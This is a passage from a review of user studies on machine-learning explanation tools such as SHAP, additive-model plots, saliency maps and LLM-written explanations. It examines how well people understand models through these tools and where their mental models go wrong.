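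These two people correctly understood that the model predicted higher incomes at 38, but they did not doubt that it should. To find a fault, people therefore need to understand the model and also have a view of what it should have learned. No plot of the model supplies that view.

Users could also distrust a tool too much. One SHAP user couldn't work out how the tool calculated its values and came to doubt whether it was an interpretability tool. Five or six people per tool are too few to show which tool is better for finding faults. The participants might also have found the same number of faults without any plots.

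### Plots with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed a larger group of 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Each participant saw plots from either SHAP or the additive model. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the global and local plots so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important, and vice versa. These explanations were false but had the same format as the true ones.

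Participants first answered four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature was third most important according to the explanation. Those who used the additive model got more answers right, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. Rearranging the names did not change these results, which is unsurprising, since finding the third-longest bar does not depend on what its label says.

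Fewer people could say what a bar measures. When Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe the axes of the plots, the answers for the axis that carried the score were as follows:

| Description of the score | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Global plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the title of the axis | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
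| Did not understand | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

The survey took 44 minutes on average, so some of those who only copied the title may have known more than they wrote. Survey length explains the answers in the bottom row less well, because many of these people mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers in the data. Someone who makes that mistake can still rank the features correctly but will misunderstand what the ranking means.

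The false explanations made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially those who used the additive model. They were no less confident that the explanation was reasonable, however, and few people in any group mentioned a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. So participants lowered their opinion of the model, although the researchers had tampered with the explanation. They had little chance to find this out because the survey did not let them run the model themselves, so they could judge an explanation by its plausibility but not by its faithfulness to the model.

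The false plots also did not make people significantly less willing to use the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment, 14 per cent were neutral and 18 per cent were against. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One, who had the genuine SHAP plots, approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to have inherited something.

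Survey participants who were more confident that they understood the plots also tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Those who read the plots more accurately, or had worked with machine learning for longer, were less inclined to deploy the model, which was the right response because it had been trained on faulty data. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these last comparisons in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

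The advantage of the additive model is hard to interpret because the two tools explained different models. Computing SHAP values for the additive model would have taken too long, so the SHAP group saw explanations of a LightGBM model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7 per cent for the additive model and 90.4 for LightGBM, but their logic may have differed because only LightGBM can learn interactions. Participants may have done better with the additive model because it was simpler, because its plots were clearer, or both. The comparison can help someone choose between the two packages, but it does not show that SHAP explains a given model badly.

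### Do experts read SHAP plots better than novices?

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to explore a model that predicted survival on the Titanic. The model, built with XGBoost, was again a sum of many decision trees. Participants read a tutorial, looked through several kinds of SHAP plot and a table of similar passengers with different predictions, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions with the plots still available.

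Novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and experts 74.2 per cent. Confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 out of 7 for novices and 6.1 for experts.

Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores more to differences in working style than in ability. Novices studied every plot closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to check before they answered. They also spent 12.1 per cent of the session on the tutorial, compared with 8.7 per cent for experts. Experts typically examined one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many then stopped consulting the plots and relied on their first impressions, or preferred to test their own hypotheses with code.

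This explanation fits what the researchers saw, but the difference in scores may be due to chance. The difference is two-thirds of one question. Given how much scores varied within each group, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, slightly more than the difference. It is safer to conclude that the experts did not do noticeably better.

The division between experts and novices is also unclear. In principle, the researchers classed people who scored 67 per cent or more on a test of AI literacy as experts and the rest as novices, with occasional changes after an interview. But in the published participant list, seven of the 11 novices had scored above 67 per cent, and one expert had scored 45 per cent. The labels therefore depend heavily on the researchers' judgement in the interviews. All the participants were aged 30 or under, and the experts had spent an average of less than two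 years in their jobs, so the results provide little evidence about people with decades of experience.

Some of the ten questions required more than reading a plot, such as how a small change in a feature would affect the prediction or whether the model contained an interaction. But participants had the plots in front of them, so a high score does not mean that they could have predicted the model's behaviour without the plots. The novices' habit of accepting SHAP plots without question also helped their scores, because the plots were genuine. The same habit would have misled them if the labels had been rearranged, as in the earlier survey.

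Novices and experts made different kinds of mistakes. One novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and took a single prediction as confirmation. Another read the plots as showing the opposite. The first was almost certainly wrong, because women survived the Titanic far more often than men. Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers and blamed SHAP. Only two of the 12 saw that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. People in the survey had made the opposite mistake, blaming the model when the explanation was false.

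### Feeling sure and being right

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI and, unlike data scientists, no code of their own to consult. The researchers suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, which psychologists first described in 2002. People tend to believe they know how everyday devices and natural phenomena work, and rate their understanding lower once they have to explain them.

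The participants acted as private lenders on an online platform. A random forest estimated the risk that each applicant would fail to repay, and a table listed 16 applicants with their features and predicted risks. Coloured shading showed the SHAP values, red where a feature raised the risk above the average of 32 per cent and blue where it lowered it. Participants could call up 16 more applicants as often as they liked, or invent an applicant and see the prediction. They saw only local explanations and had to work out for themselves how the model worked as a whole.

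The model was small enough that a person could in theory have written out all of its predictions. It used seven features, each with two to four possible values, so there were only 384 different inputs.

Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, once with 40 people under the eye of a moderator and once with 107 people online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers had told them that 1 meant knowing which features the model used, 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant knowing the effects of individual values and possible interactions. The average ratings were:

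| Participants had just | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seen predictions without explanations | (not included) | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taken a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seen their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six of them, participants saw a new applicant and chose one of five ranges for the predicted risk, such as 0 to 20 per cent. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would give 1.9 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, or about a third of the questions.

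The participants had learned a little. Their wrong answers were often close to the correct range. On average, they missed it by 1.07 steps with a moderator and 1.22 online, compared with 1.5 for always choosing the middle range and 1.7 for guessing at random. This suggests they had a rough sense of which applicants were risky. They were still far from the top of the scale, where a person would know how the features combine.

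If Chromik and colleagues had stopped after the second stage, as a simple satisfaction survey would, they could have reported that SHAP improved understanding among the online participants. Answering the test questions did not shake people's confidence. In the online group, it fell sharply only when participants saw the correct answers. The moderated group's ratings also dropped at that point, but they had already dropped once after the written explanation. At the end, 72 per cent of the online group and 63 per cent of the moderated group gave a lower rating than they had given after exploring the SHAP explanations. The online group's final ratings were also lower than those it gave before seeing any SHAP values.

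People may have judged themselves too harshly in that final drop. A rating of 4 meant only that they understood which features matter more than others. Someone could understand that and still be unable to put an applicant into the right range, so low scores do not prove that people who chose 4 had overrated themselves. But most of them lowered their ratings when they saw the results, so they had evidently expected to do better.

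After explaining the model in writing, 48 per cent of the moderated group lowered their rating, compared with 25 per cent of the online group. The moderated participants had also spent longer on the explanations, 9.8 minutes compared with 3.8, and made smaller errors in the test. Online participants were more confident in their answers despite doing slightly worse. The groups were also recruited differently, one through a university mailing list and the other through a website that recruits paid participants, so the extra time may not explain the differences in their results.

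The study shows that people felt they understood more than they could demonstrate. It's unclear how much of what they knew came from SHAP, because nobody took the test after seeing predictions alone. Seeing 16 predictions at a time, with more on request, might have been enough to get a third of the answers right. SHAP also raised confidence without improving accuracy in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' fraud-detection study, which did include decisions made without an explanation.

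### Predicting what an image classifier will do

Researchers have run better-controlled prediction tests on saliency maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) assigned people to different groups in an online study of maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The maps helped participants learn about some specific image features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond explanations of single predictions.

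The benefit turns out to depend heavily on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of map on three classification problems:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The researchers trained a network on a biased set of photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The question was whether people could discover the bias.
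- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families that people can't separate by the shape of the leaf. Participants, who were not botanists, had to pick up subtler signs such as the veins or the edge.
- **Foxes.** A standard network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

For each problem, about 240 people were split into eight groups. Six groups saw one kind of map each, and one saw no maps. The last group saw a map of the visually striking parts of the picture, computed without using the network, to check whether simply having something extra to look at makes people pay more attention.

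In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, except in the group without maps, a map for each image. They then predicted the network's answer for seven new images, which came without maps so that nobody could infer the answer from an explanation. Participants could look back at the earlier examples, so the test didn't depend on memory. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

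The network misclassified half of the husky and fox images, so a person who named the animal correctly every time would have scored no better than chance. To do well, people had to learn to predict the network's output rather than identify the animal.

Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the network's answer correctly this often:

| Map seen during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
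|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Striking regions, unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

On the first problem, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map. The improvement with Grad-CAM was large, from 62 to 82 per cent after at most 15 examples. This is the clearest positive result among these studies, and it concerns forward simulation, the most demanding of the four measures. The result also fits the task, in which the network followed one simple cue that covered a large area of the picture and was easy to put into words ("snow means wolf").

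On the leaves, people who saw plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients did significantly better than people who saw no map. The gains were smaller, partly because people without maps already reached 79 per cent in the last round. They evidently learned a good deal from the predictions alone. Without that comparison group, a score of 85 per cent would have made the maps look much more effective.

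None of the maps helped with the foxes. The groups that saw maps mostly scored a little lower than the group without them, but the differences were not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because they show which part of the image influenced the network, perhaps the ears, but not what about that part mattered. They measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful when the similarity was greater. For the foxes, the similarity was high with every method. The comparison covers only three problems, so other explanations are possible. The fox network may have made its mistakes for many different reasons, in which case no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples would have predicted them.

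These results also make it hard to recommend one kind of map. Plain gradients were among the best of the six for leaves but tied for the weakest for huskies. Only SmoothGrad was significantly helpful for both.

The unrelated maps did not raise scores much on any problem, so attention alone does not explain the successes above. The averages only weakly support Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People who saw the unrelated maps scored 3 or 4 points lower than those without maps on two of the problems and slightly higher on the third.

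These maps may help people less outside the laboratory. The researchers analyzed 723 of the 1,150 participants, excluding those who did not cooperate or failed the screening, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than typical users. Each problem also had just two classes, whereas the full ImageNet task has a thousand. But the participants were lay people with a few minutes of practice, and a developer who spends weeks with a model might learn more.

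Colin and colleagues then compared how useful each map was with how faithful it appeared to be in a deletion test. The more faithful maps were, if anything, less useful. On the two problems where maps helped people, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores.

Deletion tests are an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and six methods are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the result suggests that choosing a saliency method by its deletion score may lead to one that doesn't help its users.

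## Why do readers form wrong mental models, and what helps?

Every summary of a large model leaves something out, and readers fill the gap with their own assumptions. An accurate explanation can therefore leave them with a wrong mental model, and a remedy works only if it addresses those assumptions.

### Adding up effects that don't add up

A SHAP bar chart or a set of one-feature curves doesn't show how the features combine. A reader who wants to predict an output has to combine them somehow, and the obvious way is to add up their separate effects. This works for 4A + 4B + 4C but not for the mixed model, although both have the same bar chart. The participants in *Explanation Navigator* who applied one loan applicant's trend to others made a similar assumption.

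*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model of survival on the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived. Lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 would reverse the prediction, and so would enlarging the family from three people to five. Raising the age to 70 would not, because the passenger travelled in first class, but readers might expect it to because older passengers were less likely to survive.

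The example doesn't show how class makes the difference. Age may have less effect in first class, which would be an interaction, or first class may add so much to the score that a higher age can't bring it below the threshold. In both cases, someone who looks only at the trend for age will get the answer wrong.

### Taking importance for direction or cause

The length of an importance bar shows how much a feature matters, not whether raising the feature raises the output. People can get the direction wrong even when a plot shows it. In Naqvi and colleagues' study, one novice recalled a SHAP plot as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic.

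A curve shows how a model's prediction changes with a feature, but not what causes the change. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models to predict deaths in intensive care. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and two of the three most accurate models showed a sharp drop in risk at a value of 332. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. The curve describes the model accurately, and the model correctly predicts a lower risk for these patients, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that a value of 332 protects people.

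### Settling for a plausible answer

Kaur and colleagues use a Titanic example to introduce an experiment with 119 people who had worked with machine learning for 40 months on average. The experiment used the Adult income data, with the same fault planted in the ages as in the earlier interviews. One group got a model without ready-made plots. The others got plots from an additive model, SHAP plots, or one of two interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

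| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1 to 7) | Hints used (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| Additive model plots | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would give 40 per cent. All four groups with tools scored barely above that.

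Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited information and mental capacity. People therefore often satisfice, or choose an option that seems good enough without comparing them all. In one question, participants saw a SHAP-style breakdown of a hidden prediction for one person and had to say what the model predicted and why. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One tempting wrong answer was a low income, because the intercept (the model's starting value) was strongly negative. Someone might choose this answer after looking for the most striking bar and not adding up the rest. Another wrong answer was a low income because the person had never married, which fits a common belief about earnings.

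The short times and low effort in the two groups with static plots fit this account, as does the finding that most of the plausible but wrong answers were the ones that looked obvious from the plots. But three of the five options in each question were designed to be plausible, so random guessing would produce a plausible answer 60 per cent of the time. The SHAP group chose a plausible option in 69 of its 125 answers (55 per cent), so many of its participants may have been guessing.

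The group without ready-made plots still got hints, including code for feature importances and partial dependence values and a link to a tool for explaining single predictions. These participants read more documentation and wrote more code than the others. The experiment therefore compares people who had to produce their own explanations with people who were given finished ones. It is good evidence that a finished plot can cut an investigation short, but it doesn't show that people understand a model better without any explanation.

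Participants who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answer, but no less likely to satisfice overall. More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and more suspicious of errors in the data (0.30).

### Too much to take in

Limited memory and attention can lead readers to make errors even when an explanation is complete. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total, using linear models of New York apartment prices. A linear model has no interactions, and its weights are its entire logic, so participants' errors could not have come from something missing in the explanation.

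The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight features. Half of each group saw the model's weights, while the other half saw only its predictions. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. The researchers chose models whose rounded predictions were identical for every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

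Participants first practised on 10 apartments. For each of 12 new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They didn't follow the model more closely than the others did, although doing so would have helped, since the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own. People who saw the weights of either model were less likely to correct its mistakes on the two unusual apartments. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

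In an unplanned analysis of these two experiments, the group that saw all eight of the model's weights did worst at guessing its predictions, worse even than people who saw no weights. They may have been trying to do eight multiplications in their heads, or may have stopped paying attention to the apartment itself.

The other two experiments support the second explanation. When participants estimated each price before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. This was already visible on the screen, and the note didn't explain the model. Among participants who didn't get the note, the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but this difference almost disappeared among those who did.

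### Letting prior beliefs fill the gaps

Some people barely use the explanation. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' experiment reported relying on common sense about income: "Even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses". Such guesses are often right, because models learn many patterns people already know. They are wrong when the model has learned something unexpected, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

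Others use the explanation to confirm what they already think. In the *Gamut* study, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) asked 12 data scientists to write down their hypotheses about a model before exploring it. The participants used the model to confirm their beliefs and came to trust it when it matched them. They were also eager to justify an explanation without first asking whether it was correct. The study included no false explanations, so it can't show how often that habit leads to errors. The survey in which researchers rearranged the feature names on the plots is stronger evidence that people accept what they see.

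Talking to colleagues might expose a belief that one person takes for granted. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners and found that people in different roles often compare their mental models when interpreting a model. The interviews did not test whether those mental models became more accurate.

### How do people reason with weights and rules?

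An explanation's format also affects how easy it is to use. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two formats that describe a whole model. One format gives weights, which are the numbers by which a simple linear model multiplies each feature to imitate the AI. The other gives rules from a small decision tree that also imitates the AI. The AI was a small neural network that sorted either wines or mushrooms into two types using six features.

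They first asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted the AI's answer, and while they changed one feature to reverse it. They identified seven strategies:

| Explanation | To predict the answer | To reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Roughly calculate the total | Work backwards from the total to the value needed |
| Weights | Judge by the influence of the features, without a full calculation | Use those influences to choose a feature to change |
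| Rules | Follow the tree, comparing one feature after another with its threshold | Move a feature across a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Either | | Change whichever feature comes to mind |

They then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who uses these strategies. It stores feature values, weights and tree branches as separate items in a memory that can fail to retrieve them. To predict an answer, CoXAM accumulates noisy evidence until it has enough to decide. This process determines how likely the answer is to be correct and how long it takes. CoXAM then chooses the strategy with the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. In this account, a person who skips a calculation is acting rationally to save time.

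The main experiment had 340 participants and 27,600 trials. Weights helped most for wine, where the features had mostly linear effects, and rules helped most for mushrooms, where they did not. This fits the idea that people go wrong by adding up separate effects, because a list of weights is meant to be added up. A tree can include an interaction because each branch tests one feature given the value of another, as a split on C does for the mixed model. Two datasets can differ in many ways, so this result doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to check for interactions before choosing a format.

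Participants could read rules well enough, but when they had to rely on memory, they recalled them poorly and so predicted the AI's answers significantly less accurately. They did not have this problem with weights. With either format, reversing an answer was harder than predicting one, and changing whichever feature came to mind was the least effective way to reverse one. When the numbers were large, rough calculation worked less well than judging by influence.

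CoXAM matched people's decisions more closely than four simpler models did, including a linear model and one based on SHAP, so it is useful for testing an explanation before recruiting participants. The closer match doesn't prove that people reason as CoXAM does, since a different process could produce the same decisions.

### Glass-box models

A glass-box model avoids the risk of an explanation misrepresenting it, but readers can still misunderstand it. The best evidence in favour of glass-box models comes from the two-feature model of apartment prices. In the first experiment, the 248 people who saw its weights predicted its outputs better than any other group. With eight weights, the advantage disappeared. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the 24 people with plots of an additive model scored 44.2 per cent, not significantly better than the 25 with SHAP plots. Both groups found their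 plots easy to use. An earlier survey found that people read an additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP plots, but reading a plot is an easier task.

Chang and colleagues raise another difficulty: equally good additive models can show different effects for the same feature. They trained several on the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants in a Florida county reoffended. Three had similar accuracy, but only one gave race almost no effect. Of the other two, one showed risk rising strongly with the length of time in custody, and the other showed no effect of time in custody.

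This is a serious problem for readers who want to learn about reoffending, but less so for those who want to know how a particular model decides, because each curve describes its own model exactly and the models do use race differently. Readers go wrong when they treat one model's curves as facts about the defendants.

A flat curve can mislead readers even about the model itself. The model that gave race almost no effect came from an algorithm that always improves the most informative feature next. Such a model tends to use few features, and it can pick up the effect of race through a correlated feature, such as postcode. An auditor who sees that the model hardly uses race might wrongly conclude that its predictions are unrelated to race. A related algorithm, which takes the features in turn, gave race a visible effect with almost the same overall loss (0.586 compared with 0.589). Chang and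 colleagues recommend this second kind of model for finding bias. They did not test any readers, so their results don't show what an auditor would conclude from the curves.

### Interactive tools

Another proposal is to let people explore a model themselves. Gamut, a system built by Hohman and colleagues, displays an additive model's curves next to a breakdown of individual predictions and a table of the data. Users can adjust a feature and see how the prediction changes, or compare two houses to learn why the model gives them similar prices.

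All 12 participants used Gamut to answer the researchers' questions about the models and questions of their own, and all of them wanted to use it on their own data. They could hardly imagine answering the questions without interaction, but the study had no comparison group using static plots, so it can't show whether interaction improved their answers. Some participants mistook a breakdown of a single prediction for a description of the whole model, though Hohman and colleagues judged that by the end of the 90-minute session everyone understood how the displays fitted together.

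Kaur and colleagues compared interactive tools with static plots, and the 45 people with interactive tools were no more accurate than the 49 with static ones. The interactive group reported more effort, used more hints and found the tools harder to use, and one of them called the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate". Satisfaction was high with Gamut and low with the two commercial companies' tools, but none of these tools was shown to improve tested understanding. A simpler tool, or one that suggests a question to investigate, might do better. Changing an input and seeing the new output is still valuable in principle, because it can directly reveal an interaction that a chart leaves out.

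### Adding words to the plots

Many people find SHAP plots hard to read, so developers have tried adding text. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a package that sends SHAP values and plots to a language model, along with plain names for the features and a description of the purpose of the model being explained. The language model then writes an explanation in the reader's language.

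They tested it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, with five laypeople and two doctors. Participants rated how well they understood three versions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP plots only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Plots with text written without added context | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Plots with text written with added context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople felt that they understood much more, but nobody tested whether they did, and seven people are too few for a reliable comparison.

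The text may even encourage a misreading. One chart showed that AST, a liver enzyme, had the largest average effect on the model's predictions, and the accompanying text added that high levels of AST might indicate liver damage. That is medically reasonable, and the model probably does treat high levels as a sign of disease, but a chart of average effects doesn't show this. Readers can't tell which sentences describe the model and which come from the language model's general knowledge, so the text can make a prior belief look like a finding. During development, the language model also sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own, so Dwiyanti and colleagues now define both in its instructions.

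Text written from a fixed template avoids invented details. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained models on features that people had rated as easy to understand, and turned the SHAP values into sentences. In side-by-side comparisons, participants preferred these explanations to ones based on the most informative features. When people rated the explanations separately, the difference was not statistically significant. Preferences and ratings show how good an explanation seems to readers, but they don't test whether readers can predict the model's output.

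Their template states whether each feature is above or below average and whether it supports the prediction. For the mixed model at A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, it would produce a sentence such as "The output is high because A and B are above average and C is below average." This is correct for that input, but a reader could easily conclude that a high B always raises the output, when it lowers the output if C = 1. Clearer wording doesn't prevent this mistake, because the template leaves out how B's effect depends on C.

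### Several explanations at once

Different kinds of plot leave out different things, so combining them should help in principle. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP to DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts tried it, with half of each group working through the explanations one after another and the other half looking at all three together.

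Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (p = 0.38), but with ten people in each, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The test statistic implies that a person from one group would be more satisfied than a person from the other in about 62 per cent of all possible pairs.

In the study by Abarca and colleagues, between 80 and 100 per cent of participants completed each task, but the tasks were to open, generate, analyse and compare explanations, not to predict the model's output. The researchers also report that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable. The study doesn't support that claim because it had no group without explanations.

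### Practice with feedback

People who guess a model's output and then see the real one can notice that their mental model is wrong. Seeing their test results made participants in Chromik and colleagues' study less confident, but nobody took a second test, so the study doesn't show that feedback improves predictions.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave all 24 students in their first study feedback after each of ten predictions, to help them learn from their mistakes. There was no group without feedback to compare them with. In Colin and colleagues' leaf experiment, even the people without maps did better by the last round, which may mean that practice helps.

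The experiments on apartment prices suggest that it also helps to write down an estimate before looking at the model. People who did this were better at correcting the model's mistakes when they later saw its weights, although they were compared with participants in separate experiments. To test feedback itself, researchers would need to show two groups the same explanations, let only one group check its guesses against the model's answers, and then ask both groups to predict the model's answers for new inputs.
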